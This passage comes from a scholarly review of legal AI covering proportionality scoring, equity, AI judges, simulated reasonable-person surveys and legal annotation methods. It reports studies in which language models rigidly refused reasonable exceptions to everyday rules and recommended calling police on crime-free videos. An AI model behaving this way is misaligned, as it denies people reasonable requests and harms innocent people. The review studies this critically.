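| The law is acceptable in general but too harsh on a few people | In the library case, only publishers with high costs per copy were entitled to compensation |

In these cases the court mostly avoided deciding whether one value outweighs another. The few remaining decisions came closer to Alexy's model. Nearly all concerned criminal law or procedure, and even there the court made only marginal corrections, such as shortening the list of crimes for which the police could use a particular power.

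An annotator who coded the library case as "property: 4, public information: 2" would therefore record a comparison the court did not make. The label "balancing" would be accurate but would not distinguish the four patterns. Labelling the patterns themselves may be more useful, because they depend partly on facts an annotator can check, such as the 10% figure.

Petersen did the classification himself, so nobody knows how often a second reader would agree. The figure covers only laws that the court struck down. Laws it upheld may have had similar inconsistencies, and a model would need those cases too to learn which inconsistencies the court tolerates.

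### Reasoning with approximate quantities

In *The Logic of Proportionality*, Sartor (2013) defends quantitative reasoning without relying on exact scores. He cites research suggesting that people and some animals can estimate, add and even multiply quantities without using numerals. For example, a person can see that one line is about twice as long as another without measuring either. If people can judge values in the same way, they can tell roughly how far apart two interferences are, as well as rank them as light, moderate or serious. Petersen says an ordinal scale lacks this information about distance.

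The evidence for this is stronger for lines than for values. People can check a judgement about two lines by measuring them, but they can't measure privacy that way, and Sartor assumes that what holds for lines also holds for values. His examples of agreement about values are mostly rankings, such as that storing personal data for longer restricts privacy more. Rough estimates would also not help with the phone-records law, where the result depends on whether a ratio is slightly above or below two. Sartor accepts that people will sometimes remain in doubt.

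His account is most helpful in separating what each step of the test requires:

- A measure that harms a right is *suitable* if it promotes some permissible aim.
- It is *necessary* if no alternative serves the aim at least as well and harms the right less.
- It is *balanced* if its total benefits are at least as great as its total harms.

The first two steps only require comparisons within a single value, such as which of two laws protects health better. An annotator could record "better", "worse" or "equal" and never compare health with property. Only balancing needs a way to add up effects on different values. Sartor calculates the total as

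total benefit = Σ (weight of the value × share of its achievable benefit gained or lost)

Suppose privacy weighs three times as much as safety. A law that removes 10% of the achievable benefit from privacy and adds 50% of the achievable benefit from safety has a harm of 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 and a gain of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. It passes, although it harms the weightier value, because its effect on safety is five times its effect on privacy. Sartor's version can handle any number of values, and it can reflect that losing some privacy matters more when little is left. But it assumes that each measure has one certain outcome, so it leaves out Alexy's reliability factor. It also adds up values as if they were independent, which Sartor admits is a simplification.

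Sartor also considers the objection that judges could reach any result by changing their inputs. He replies that new assessments must fit the constitution, legislation and earlier decisions. If a court has held that a law was proportionate, another law that harms the same right less and serves the same aim better must be proportionate too. This constrains judges, but it has the same gap as the priorities taken from *Keeble v Hickeringill*. The precedent does not settle whether a law that harms the right less but also achieves less is proportionate.

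A precedent also does not establish how widely it applies. In *Costa and Pavan v Italy*, a couple who both carried a serious genetic disease and already had a child with it challenged an Italian ban on testing embryos before implantation. The Strasbourg court found the ban disproportionate but stated no general rule. Sartor lists five rules that would fit the decision. The narrowest protects only couples who already have a child with this disease, while the broadest would also rule out bans on cloning and genetic engineering. A dataset would record "disproportionate" under any of the five. A model trained on that label would apply a rule that the court had not chosen, however it generalised.

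In *A quantitative approach to proportionality*, a later restatement of his argument, Sartor (2018) concedes that most constitutional cases offer no sensible way to assign numbers. His argument therefore supports judges who weigh values roughly in their heads much more than it supports a dataset that records privacy as 0.7.

### Scoring a ban on coal stoves

*Tipping the Scales* (Araszkiewicz, Zurek and colleagues, 2025) uses such numbers anyway, to explain a decision after the fact. In 2016 the regional parliament banned heating with coal or wood in the Polish city of Kraków, which had severe smog. Opponents argued that the ban was disproportionate and violated property rights and equal treatment. The parliament replied that milder rules, such as compulsory filters, would not protect health and the environment well enough. The courts upheld the ban.

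The model gives each value a minimum level that any regulation must reach, and then scores three possible regulations from 0 to 1.

| Value | Minimum | No limits on stoves | Filters required | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private property | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Equal rights | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Health | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Environment | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Having no limits fails on health and the environment, so the model rules it out however well it protects property. This improves on a simple sum, in which a large gain for one value could make up for destroying another.

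The other two options pass, and the model compares how far they exceed the minimums. For each of the four values, it adds 0.01 to the surplus, so that a surplus of zero still gives a result, and takes the logarithm. It then averages the four figures. A logarithm rises steeply at first and then flattens out, so the first improvements above the minimum count most. Araszkiewicz and colleagues compare this to moving house, where going from 50 to 70 square metres changes daily life much more than going from 220 to 240. The method therefore favours options that spread their benefits over several values.

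The ban has surpluses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3:

(log 0.11 + log 0.11 + log 0.31 + log 0.31) / 4 = −0.73

The filter rule has surpluses of 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, which give −1.08. The ban has the higher score, so it wins, as it did in court. (The published example divides by three instead of four and gets −0.98 and −1.44, but the order is the same.)

A different minimum could reverse the result. If the minimum for property were 0.75, the ban, at 0.7, would fail and the filter rule would be the only acceptable option. The stove owners' lawyers could reasonably have argued for a higher minimum, and nothing in the calculation would show that they were wrong. Araszkiewicz and colleagues suggest that experts could set the minimums or derive them from earlier judgments.

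They present their numbers as one possible set of assumptions, which users can examine and change, and claim only that it is compatible with the decision, not that it is true. They add that the choice is not completely arbitrary, because only numbers within certain ranges lead to the court's result. That is correct, but the ranges are wide. The example has four minimums and twelve scores, and only one court decision to test them against. The researchers plan to apply the model to larger sets of cases, which would narrow the ranges if the courts' judgments are consistent enough for a single set of numbers to fit them.

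## Coding equity and reasonableness

In the library case, the German Constitutional Court left a general rule in place but corrected it for the few publishers it burdened too heavily. This kind of correction is equity in its oldest sense. Equity is hard to turn into data because the cases that call for it are unlike most cases in a dataset. Reasonableness comes up far more often, but lawyers disagree about whether it describes how people behave or how they ought to behave.

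### Correcting a rule that misfires

Aristotle explained equity in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Laws have to be general, so some cases will always fall outside what the lawmaker had in mind. If the general wording would produce a wrong result in such a case, the judge should decide as the lawmaker would have if they had known the facts. Aristotle compared this to the lead ruler that builders used on the island of Lesbos, which bent to fit the shape of the stone.

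*Riggs v Palmer* (1889) is a famous modern example. Francis Palmer had left most of his property to his grandson Elmer. Elmer, who was 16, feared that his grandfather would change the will, so he poisoned him. New York's statutes on wills made no exception for murderers, so on a literal reading Elmer would inherit. The state's highest court refused to let him inherit and cited Aristotle's definition of equity. Two judges dissented because they thought the legislature had fixed the rules for wills and the court had no power to change them.

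English law also uses "equity" for the rules on trusts, injunctions and other matters that grew out of the old Court of Chancery. That court began by correcting harsh results, but its practice gradually became a set of fixed rules. A search for the word "equity" would therefore return many judgments in which the court did not correct a harsh result.

Some philosophers think judges should not have this power. Kant called equity "a mute divinity that must not be heard", as the legal philosopher Tasioulas notes in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*. Tasioulas defends both equity and mercy, which is leniency out of compassion. He points out that legal rules can include mercy. For example, sentencing guidelines can treat an offender's repentance as a reason for a lighter sentence. A dataset can have a column for repentance, but not for every ground for compassion a judge might meet.

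### Why equitable decisions look like errors

Suppose that in a dataset of 1,000 disputes over wills, the court followed the wording of the law in 995 and departed from it in five, each time for a different reason. A program that always follows the wording would be 99.5% accurate but wrong in all five cases that required equity.

A model is unlikely to do much better, because it has only one example of each reason. Developers also limit how closely a model can fit individual cases, so that it doesn't memorise mistakes in the data. If a clerk entered the wrong outcome in another ten cases, those cases would look just like the equitable decisions in the dataset, with ordinary facts and an unexpected result. A developer who removed suspicious cases could easily delete *Riggs v Palmer* along with the clerk's errors.

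A column for "the heir killed the testator" would solve the problem, but nobody is likely to add one before the first such case. Many American states have since passed laws that stop killers from inheriting, so the fact is now easy to code. A dataset can record past corrections like this and still not help with a new one.

Language models might cope better, since they learned from a huge range of text, not just one set of cases. DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, tested this with everyday rules. In one scenario, a shop accepts returned shirts only in their original condition, and a customer's shirt arrived torn. The study had 303 human participants, and 72.7% of those who saw this version would accept the return, while the models mostly refused. In another scenario, a friend asks for flour costing no more than $10, and the shop charges $10.01. 92.3% of people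 would buy it.

People also paid attention to the size of the exception. Most (90.6%) refused a delivery 15 miles outside a restaurant's delivery area, but 59.6% approved one 0.01 miles outside. The models usually refused whatever the distance. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 combinations of scenario and exception, Anthropic's in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48.

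These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may be more flexible. The researchers found a partial remedy in further training on people's decisions and explanations, which brought the models much closer to human answers. Telling a model to apply an ethical theory barely helped. For OpenAI's models, 50 training examples were enough, and the improvement carried over to new scenarios. Training on explanations generally worked better than training on yes-or-no labels alone.

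That is a good reason to record a court's reasons for making an exception as well as the exception itself. But the scenarios were much easier than a real case, because each one stated the unusual fact in a sentence or two. The researchers also used people's answers as the standard, whereas a court would have to decide whether the popular exception was legally justified.

### Equity and inconsistency

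Judges can also depart from rules for bad reasons. Cass Sunstein, Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony call unwanted variation in judgements "noise". Tasioulas recounts their example from the American asylum system, which assigned applications to judges at random. One judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. Sunstein argues that an algorithm would at least give the same applicant the same answer on a Monday as on a Wednesday.

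Tasioulas replies that a departure from a rule is not noise if there is a good reason for it. When a rule would cause an unforeseen injustice, he thinks reason requires an exception. Whether discretion adds noise then depends on whether such reasons exist and how reliably judges recognise them.

This is a good answer to anyone who treats all discretion as noise. But whether judges are reliable is a question of fact, and the asylum figures are evidence against it. Because cases were assigned randomly, unusual cases are very unlikely to explain a gap of 83 percentage points. The figures do not identify which decisions were wrong, so a developer who replaced each decision with what the average judge would have done would remove justified exceptions along with arbitrary results.

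Some variation between judges may not be an error. Suppose the law allows two to four years in prison for an offence, and two judges give identical offenders two years and three years. Both sentences are lawful, and Tasioulas notes that people disagree about whether the difference is unfair. In a dataset, these would be identical cases with different labels, and both labels would be correct.

### What the data leave out

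Van Grunsven (2026), in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, argues that good judging depends partly on moral perception, which means seeing other people as individuals whose lives and experiences matter. A judge who meets a defendant may notice that a broad rule does not suit his situation and use her discretion to depart from it. Software needs information that someone has recorded in a usable form, so it can miss what the judge noticed. Van Grunsven also worries that a model trained on old rulings would repeat the view of people expressed in them, whereas judges change their minds and new judges replace them.

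She concedes that perception can be biased. She cites research finding that employers won 92% of the court cases in the ten years after the Americans with Disabilities Act took effect. Like Judge Street's rejection rate, this figure does not prove bias on its own, but it is a reason not to assume that judges see disabled people accurately just because they meet them. The argument is more convincing for trials and sentencing hearings than for appeals, which judges often decide from documents without meeting the person concerned.

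The Chinese legal scholar Shen also starts from the individual case but sees software as a useful check on a judge's intuition and prejudice. A judge who disagrees with its output has to turn reasons that satisfied her into reasons that would convince someone else. Shen worries that court data may be inaccurate or incomplete and that context may be missing. A judge also can't question an algorithm whose workings she can't see.

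On this view, a system that has only learned the usual pattern could still be useful in a case like *Riggs v Palmer*. It could show the judge that courts almost always follow the wording of the statute. She would then have to explain why this case is different, as she should in any good equitable decision. But a busy judge might take the message as a warning and follow the wording.

### Decisions without reasons

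Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, makes an objection that would apply even to a program that never got a case wrong. He imagines a "syntax monster" that can predict every word a human judge would write, using only patterns in earlier texts. Suppose it orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The true answer is that certain words tend to follow certain others. This explains the output but offers no justification for making Tom pay. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that all data-driven AI has this problem because it works from correlations, and that a legal decision should rest on reasons.

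The American law professor Eugene Volokh thinks AI systems should be judged by their results, and he would accept their written opinions if these persuaded expert lawyers at least as well as a human judge's. Ebrahimi Afrouzi responds that a persuasive opinion is not enough if the reasons in it did not produce the decision. Tasioulas illustrates the risk with a program that researchers trained to tell wolves from huskies. They discovered that it relied on whether there was snow in the picture. Such a program could be right most of the time for a reason unrelated to the animals.

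Another reply is that human judges are no better, since their decisions come from brain cells that don't understand law. Ebrahimi Afrouzi says this compares the wrong things, because brain cells correspond to a computer's circuits, while people give reasons at a higher level. He adds that an algorithm can be reduced to its circuits but human reasoning can't be reduced to brain cells. This seems the weakest step in his argument. If legal reasoning can arise from cells that don't understand law, he needs to show why it could never arise from calculations, but he mostly appeals to a "widespread consensus" about the mind. He is more worried about juries, which give no reasons for their verdicts, and accepts that he may have to limit his argument to trials without them.

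He deliberately sets a low standard for a legal reason: "Because there is a rule" is enough, even if the rule is bad. A program that returns a decision for Keeble because one stated rule takes priority over another seems to meet that standard. The objection is therefore much stronger against models trained on outcomes than against hand-built systems of factors and priorities. It also matters less for decision support, as long as the judge decides for her own reasons and doesn't simply adopt the output.

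Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, doubts that human judges explain themselves as fully as this debate assumes. Judges are sometimes unsure what they ought to do, even when they know all the facts. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that the law requires her to apply a mortgage contract as written, and a 40% chance that it requires an exception. A family loses its home if she wrongly applies the wording, whereas a bank loses £50 if she wrongly makes an exception. It may be rational for her to make the exception, even though she thinks the law probably does not require it. Her written opinion would probably argue for the exception without mentioning the odds, so it would not fully explain her decision.

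Cox argues that the same kind of uncertainty is a problem for machines. Developers usually have to fix a program's objective in advance. If they chose "apply the wording" because it seemed more likely to be right, the program would take the home to save the bank £50. They could instead give it probabilities and losses to weigh. But someone would still have to choose the numbers and put a family's home on the same scale as the reliability of contracts, which raises the problem of incommensurability again.

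### Who may judge

Most of these objections would weaken if programs improved. But someone could accept that a program made excellent decisions and still object to giving it the authority to make them. Tasioulas argues that a human judge can commit herself to the law and take responsibility for her decision in a particular case. The losing party may value this even if they think the decision is wrong. Tasioulas also values the relationship between judge and citizen, who both use their own reason to understand and follow the same law.

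Defenders of AI judges reply that people would still be responsible, because people design these systems and decide to use them. Tasioulas agrees that this is important, but he thinks responsibility for a system in general differs from responsibility for what happened to one person. He leaves open how much more accurate a machine would have to be to outweigh the difference.

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson make a related democratic argument that judges should be exposed to the process and effects of their own decisions, as human judges are because they could one day be defendants. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (2023) that this requirement serves other goals, which might be achievable without it if the judge were a machine. He opposes AI judges but rejects one of the main democratic arguments against them.

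Insisting on human judges can also prolong delays. Tasioulas cites backlogs of 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil, and while people wait, no judge is answerable to them. Ebrahimi Afrouzi responds that courts are slow because governments choose to underfund them. That may be right, but it is little help to people whose governments will not pay for more judges. Decision support could avoid part of this dilemma by speeding up a judge's work while leaving her responsible for the result.

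### The reasonable person: average, ideal or both

Reasonableness is easier to find in court records than equity because courts apply it every day, but it is difficult to know what the records describe. The early English case *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837) used the standard of a man of ordinary prudence, which seems to describe the average person.

*The T.J. Hooper* (1932) suggests that the reasonable person is an ideal person rather than a typical one. Two tugs lost their barges in a storm off the American coast. Neither had a working radio, so the crews missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held these owners liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, "but strictly it is never its measure". If common practice set the standard, a whole industry could avoid liability by being equally careless.

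Other scholars, including Kevin Tobia, whose work Arbel (2025) cites in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, argue that the concept of the reasonable person is partly statistical and partly prescriptive. If people think the average driver checks their tyres once a year and the ideal driver checks them every week, a mixed standard might call once a month reasonable. Arbel also cites an experiment by Simpson and colleagues, in which people judging someone else's harmful act relied more on what they would have done themselves than on any idea of a prudent person.

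In an experiment by Christopher Jaeger, participants judged negligence mainly by what other people do. They read about four accidents in which someone had failed to take a precaution, then judged whether the person was negligent and how sure they were. Jaeger combined the two answers into a 21-point score. He varied whether 90% or 10% of people took the precaution, and whether it was cheap enough to be worth taking. The average score was 15.25 when the precaution was common and 10.27 when it was rare. Cost made a difference of only 1.1 points, which could have been chance.

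### Arbel's experiments with simulated people

Arbel asked whether language models would give the same answers. If they did, a judge could get a rough idea of public opinion without paying for a survey. He repeated Jaeger's study and two others, collecting about 10,000 answers from models including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A model that sees two versions of a story side by side may give the answers the researcher seems to want. Arbel therefore presented each story in a new session with no memory of the others. In the main tests, he also told the model to answer as a particular person, such as a 61-year-old married homeowner with a high school education. He compared how far the answers moved when the story changed, because a model's rating of 6 may not mean the same as a person's.

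The second study, by Roseanna Sommers, described a customer who buys an item only to collect reward points and plans to give it to charity. In one version, the clerk lies about the item, saying it is a bicycle when it is a camera. In the other, the clerk lies about the points. Participants thought the lie about the points mattered more to the customer, yet they also thought he had consented more in that version.

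| What changed | Effect on people | Average effect on models |
|---|---|---|
| Precaution was common, not rare (negligence, 21 points) | +4.98 | +9.71 |
| Precaution was worth its cost (negligence, 21 points) | +1.11, possibly chance | +4.41 |
| Lie was about points, not the item (how much it mattered, 7 points) | +0.85 | +1.40 |
| Lie was about points, not the item (consent, 7 points) | +1.04 | +0.35 |

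All the average effects went in the same direction as in the human studies, but their sizes often differed greatly. Common practice affected the models' judgements about twice as strongly as people's, and cost affected them four times as strongly. The models' average consent ratings for the two lies were also much lower, at 2.08 and 2.42, against 3.68 and 4.72 for people. Six of the seven models in the negligence study gave more weight to common practice than to cost, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception.

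The third study, by Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, was about a company that promises there is no fee, though the small print in its contract allows it to charge $2.99 for every payment. Ordinary people rated the fee low for fairness, higher for consent and highest for the chance that a court would enforce it. All eight models gave the same order, but this is weak evidence that they were imitating ordinary people, because respondents with legal training also gave that order. In their scores, five models were closer to ordinary people and three to the legally trained respondents, a split that could easily be chance.

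Arbel concludes that the models are better at identifying what tends to matter to people than at measuring how much it matters. That seems fair, but there are reasons for more caution. The human studies were published in 2020 and 2021, so the models may have seen the results in training. Running separate sessions does not prevent this, and Arbel accepts that he cannot fully rule it out. The thousands of sessions also come from only eight models, so they cannot be counted as thousands of independent respondents.

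He argues that the models must have learned from everyday discussion because legal textbooks would have led them to different answers. This is doubtful for consent, because a model could have learned the pattern from law books. American contract law also treats a lie about the basic nature of an agreement as especially serious, since it can prevent a contract from existing at all, while other important lies usually just allow the victim to cancel.

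Arbel also notes that the models favour majority opinion, are less reliable for small groups, and go out of date as attitudes change. Feminist scholars have long complained that the "reasonable person" was really a reasonable man, and a model that reflects the majority could repeat that bias.

### Why lay opinion does not settle the law

How much lay opinion matters depends on the legal question. Some rules against misleading advertising depend on what a typical consumer would understand. For these rules, a good survey of consumers could supply the gold label, and a simulation might be a cheap first test. In *Leonard v PepsiCo* (1999), for example, a judge decided that no reasonable person would take a television advert as a serious offer to exchange a fighter jet for Pepsi points. Arbel suggests that she could have checked her intuition against simulated teenagers, the advert's target audience.

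Negligence is different because the law also asks what people should have done. Learned Hand later proposed a formula for this. Someone is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a radio costs $100 and would prevent a 1-in-100 chance of losing a $50,000 barge. The expected loss is $500, so the owner should buy the radio even if no other owner has one. Jaeger's participants were much more lenient when a precaution was rare. A model that matched them perfectly might therefore have excused the owners in *The T.J. Hooper*.

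Arbel accepts that judges may overrule public opinion in such cases. He wants the models to work like a dictionary, which a judge can consult but need not follow. If simulated people disagree with her, she should say she is making a choice about values rather than claim to know what everyone thinks. This would make some judgments more honest, provided the simulation was accurate for the people concerned.

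Lay opinion can also be mistaken about the law. In the contract study, ordinary people were more likely than the lawyers to expect a court to enforce the hidden fee. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers regard the company's conduct as fraud, although Arbel thinks some courts might disagree. If a developer used the ordinary people's answers as gold labels, the model would learn from the people most likely to be misled that small print can override a spoken promise.

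## Asking people to label legal judgements

A developer who does not trust ordinary people's answers about a legal standard can ask lawyers instead. But lawyers disagree too, and their answers depend on how the developer words the question and what information comes with each case. The developer also has to decide how many people label each case and what to record when they disagree.

### Asking about the facts or about the rule

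Suppose an apartment building bans dogs that are large, badly groomed or aggressive. A developer automating the ban could show people photos of dogs and ask whether each dog breaks the rule. Or the developer could ask only whether each dog is large, badly groomed or aggressive, and have a program apply the rule to the answers. In theory, both methods should produce the same labels.

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that they do not. They tested the dog rule and three others they had made up: a dress code, a school meal policy and guidelines for online comments. Each rule listed three features, and anything with at least one of them broke the rule. The researchers chose 2,000 photos or comments for each rule and recruited 3,373 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Every item received 20 labels in each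 of three conditions:

- In the descriptive condition, people said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a violation if someone ticked any feature.
- In the normative condition, people read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer.
- In the context condition, people answered the descriptive questions but also learned the setting, for example that the dogs would live in small indoor spaces.

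People found fewer violations when they judged directly whether a rule had been broken. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The descriptive and normative answers differed significantly for 3.5% of comments, the lowest share, and 37.8% of meals, the highest. The share rose to 63% for the meals whose features people disagreed about most.

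Asking three questions creates more chances for a mistake. If people wrongly tick each feature 5% of the time, a program that looks for any of the three will report a violation for 14% of harmless items. But this cannot be the whole explanation for the gap, because people in the descriptive condition also ticked 11 of the 12 individual features more often. Context does not explain the gap either, since answers in the context condition still differed significantly from the normative ones. In smaller checks, it made no significant difference whether people gave their verdict before or after assessing the features, or whether the question was about compliance or violation.

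Balagopalan and colleagues hypothesize that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation because a wrong verdict, unlike a wrong description, could harm someone. This seems plausible. Criminal courts deliberately do the same when they acquit in doubtful cases.

The gap also affected models trained on the labels. When tested against normative labels, models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate than those trained on normative ones, and they reported too many violations. The drop in accuracy was about as large as that caused by making 20 to 40% of the training labels noisy or removing 50 to 95% of the data. For the comments, switching a small model from descriptive to normative labels raised accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model and keeping the descriptive labels raised it by only 2.1%.

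### Does this apply to lawyers?

Crowd workers in this experiment applied invented rules to strangers' clothes and lunches, and their mistakes harmed nobody. The researchers also picked items in which at least one feature was arguably present. A court's routine cases would probably include more clear ones, narrowing the gap. Lawyers might separate facts from verdicts more strictly than crowd workers, or they might be even more cautious because they are used to burdens of proof.

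No direct replication with lawyers and real legal rules seems to have appeared since. The closest later work, *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (2024), asked language models about surveillance videos and found that their advice often did not match their own account of the facts. When a video showed no crime, Gemini and Claude still recommended calling the police around 40% of the time. These recommendations were harsher than the facts supported, whereas the people in the earlier experiment were more lenient. A developer therefore can't correct descriptive labels by assuming that real verdicts are always milder.

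The accuracy figures also depend on the normative answers being correct, which Balagopalan and colleagues accept is an open question. If a building bans large dogs, someone who agrees that a dog is large but lets it stay may be showing good judgement or ignoring the rule. A developer who wants to reproduce how people decide should ask for verdicts, but one who wants to check whether people follow the rule also needs separate labels for the facts.

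### Splitting a legal test into questions

Some evidence favours asking about the parts of a legal test. European Union law requires member states to punish incitement to hatred or violence against groups defined by characteristics such as race, religion or national origin. *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues, 2020) turns this law into yes-or-no questions about whether a post targets a protected group and whether it incites hatred or violence. If both answers are yes, the post counts as punishable.

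The first experiment with the method used 156 invented German posts. Public prosecutors, who relied on their own training, agreed well about which posts were punishable. Laypeople given only the text of the German statute agreed poorly, but those who answered the separate questions agreed better, both with each other and with the prosecutors. Some of this improvement may come from the guidelines, which drew on definitions from German case law, rather than from splitting the legal test into questions.

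Two laypeople then labelled a full dataset of 1,000 posts, and a lawyer labelled 101 of them as a check. The table shows the range of kappa across the three pairs of annotators.

| Question | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Does the post target a protected group? | 0.52–0.70 |
| Does it incite hatred or violence? | 0.52–0.69 |
| Does it incite hatred? | 0.00–0.39 |
| Is it punishable? | 0.33–0.43 |

Zufall and colleagues conclude that people agree on the facts but disagree on the interpretation. This is only a partial explanation. The last label follows automatically from the others, so a disagreement about either the group or the conduct can carry over into it. Only about 4% of the posts were punishable, which also tends to lower kappa. The low agreement on hatred also shows that splitting the test did not remove the value judgement, because annotators still had to decide whether a post went beyond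 contempt and incited hatred.

*Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (2026) uses the same posts to test a system in which a language model answers each question and fixed rules combine the answers. This makes it easy to see which answer decided a case. But the system would classify too many posts as punishable if the model, like the crowd workers, found features more readily than violations.

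In *Towards Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* (2023), ten law students instead gave the verdict first, saying whether a post violated a legal definition of hate speech, and added details afterwards. That order fits a system meant to predict verdicts, and the details still record some of the reasons.

### Two experts read the same facts

The material annotators see can affect their labels as much as the question they are asked. In *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023), Xu, Santosh and colleagues gave 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights to two experts in human rights law. One had worked at the court as a lawyer and the other as a trainee. Applicants often rely on several articles of the Convention, so the 40 cases produced 76 case-article pairs. For each pair, the experts read the court's account of the facts, predicted whether the court had found a violation,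 and highlighted the words that supported their prediction.

Expert A in Namazov and colleagues' study knew that the court had found a violation. Xu and colleagues did not tell their experts the outcome, because someone who disagrees with a decision may give distorted reasons for it.

The mean kappa was 0.24, with values for individual pairs ranging from −0.03 to 0.56. The measure is strict because it compares single words, so two lawyers with the same reason in mind can score low if they highlight different sentences about it. The two experts also marked different amounts of text, averaging 485 and 373 words per pair. The low kappa therefore shows weak agreement about which words matter, but it doesn't measure agreement about who should win. It also can't be compared directly with agreement in the German proportionality dataset, where annotators labelled whole sentences.

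Xu and colleagues worked with the experts to sort the possible causes of disagreement:

| Source | Cause | How it can arise in Strasbourg cases |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Genuine ambiguity | The Convention's abstract wording allows several interpretations |
| Data | The way staff wrote the text | The facts section repeats events or describes them inconsistently |
| Data | Missing context | The annotator knows the applicant relied on Article 6, but not on which of its guarantees |
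| Annotator | Noise | Someone is careless, or the software is awkward |
| Annotator | Subjectivity | Lawyers differ in training, opinions and familiarity with a case |
| Annotator | Change over time | The annotator's views or the case law change |

They then looked for signs of these causes and compared how far the experts agreed with and without each sign.

| Sign | Mean kappa when present | Mean kappa when absent |
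|---|---|---|
| The court's database omits this allegation | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| The allegation is about Article 6 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| The judges were divided | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| The court listed the case as a key case | 0.25 | 0.24 |

Agreement was also lower when the facts section had more paragraphs. The clearest pattern is that the experts struggled when they did not know exactly what the applicant had alleged. HUDOC often lists only the main allegations, and the researchers found inconsistent records for about a quarter of the 50 cases they checked (40 test and ten pilot). They corrected the lists for their experts, but the lists still did not show which allegations were secondary. A developer could fix this fairly easily by giving annotators the exact complaint.

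Surprisingly, the experts agreed more on cases that had divided the judges. Xu and colleagues suggest that the law may have become settled by the time the experts read these cases. They also report that the experts agreed more on which words were relevant when they predicted different outcomes, but their description of the coding implies the opposite, so this result is hard to rely on. The study used two experts and 40 cases, so all these patterns need testing on a larger sample.

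Instructions also need to state what outside knowledge annotators may use. In *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024), three legal experts judged whether tweets were prosecutable. One expert judged a tweet prosecutable after considering its timing, the political climate and an implied reference to the wall on the US–Mexico border. An annotator who considered only the words could reach a different answer without making a mistake.

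### Choosing and training annotators

Balagopalan and colleagues paid about $23,800 for their labels, or roughly five cents each time someone labelled an item. Lawyers cost far more, so many legal datasets rely on students. The Hong Kong dataset *HKJudge* (2026) used ten graduate students of legal linguistics, selected from 30 candidates. The researchers trained them until they matched gold labels more than 80% of the time, and senior experts helped with borderline passages.

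Training annotators against gold labels should reduce careless errors, but it also teaches them to adopt the views of whoever wrote those labels. If the annotators then agree with each other, that shows they can apply the instructions consistently, but it is weaker evidence that other lawyers would accept the same labels.

Agreement also varies with the type of label. *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026) measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read much like kappa. Annotators reached 0.88 on passages of background facts and 0.57 on passages of legal analysis. But they reached only 0.45 on procedural history, so value judgements are not the only source of disagreement.

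In *JUDGEBERT* (2025), annotators judged whether one sentence preserved the legal meaning of another, and their agreement was close to chance (alpha = 0.10). The paper presents this as unproblematic because it reflects the complexity of the task, but unclear instructions could also have caused it, so it may still be a problem.

The choice of statistic matters as well. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) warns that kappa can mislead when one label is much more common than the others, and recommends a measure called Gwet's AC1. Take again the two lawyers who agreed on 80 of 100 cases but had a kappa of only 0.375, because each of them answered "reasonable" 80 times. AC1 estimates chance agreement as 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, which gives

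AC1 = (0.80 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32) = 0.71

The same answers score poorly on one measure and well on the other. A developer can avoid this problem by also publishing the counts.

### Majority votes

According to *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025), many legal datasets have only one annotator per document or do not report agreement between annotators. When several people label each case, the simplest way to get a gold label is to take the majority answer.

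Majority voting works well against careless mistakes. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But this calculation assumes there is a right answer. Suppose 60% of lawyers would call a driver's conduct reasonable and 40% would not. A panel of three lawyers chosen at random would return "unreasonable" 35% of the time. The gold label would then depend largely on which lawyers the developer hired.

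An even number of annotators can also produce ties. *JUDGEBERT* broke ties at random for two of its other labels, so a model trained on those labels would learn some answers that no majority supported.

### Expert adjudication

Another method is to have an expert settle the disagreements. In *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism*, a specialist in legal argumentation resolved every disagreement. This makes the labels more consistent but gives the expert a great deal of influence over them.

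In the French study *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues, 2026), two legal experts judged whether passages from court decisions applied a particular article of the Civil Code without naming it. They labelled 1,015 pairs of a passage and an article, and agreed on 66.6% of them, with a kappa of 0.33. The other 339 went to an adjudicator.

The adjudicator answered "no" in 92.6% of the disputes, so only 25 of the 450 final "yes" labels came from adjudication. Both original experts had agreed on the other 425. Requiring both to say "yes" would therefore have produced almost the same dataset. A more generous adjudicator could have added hundreds of positive labels.

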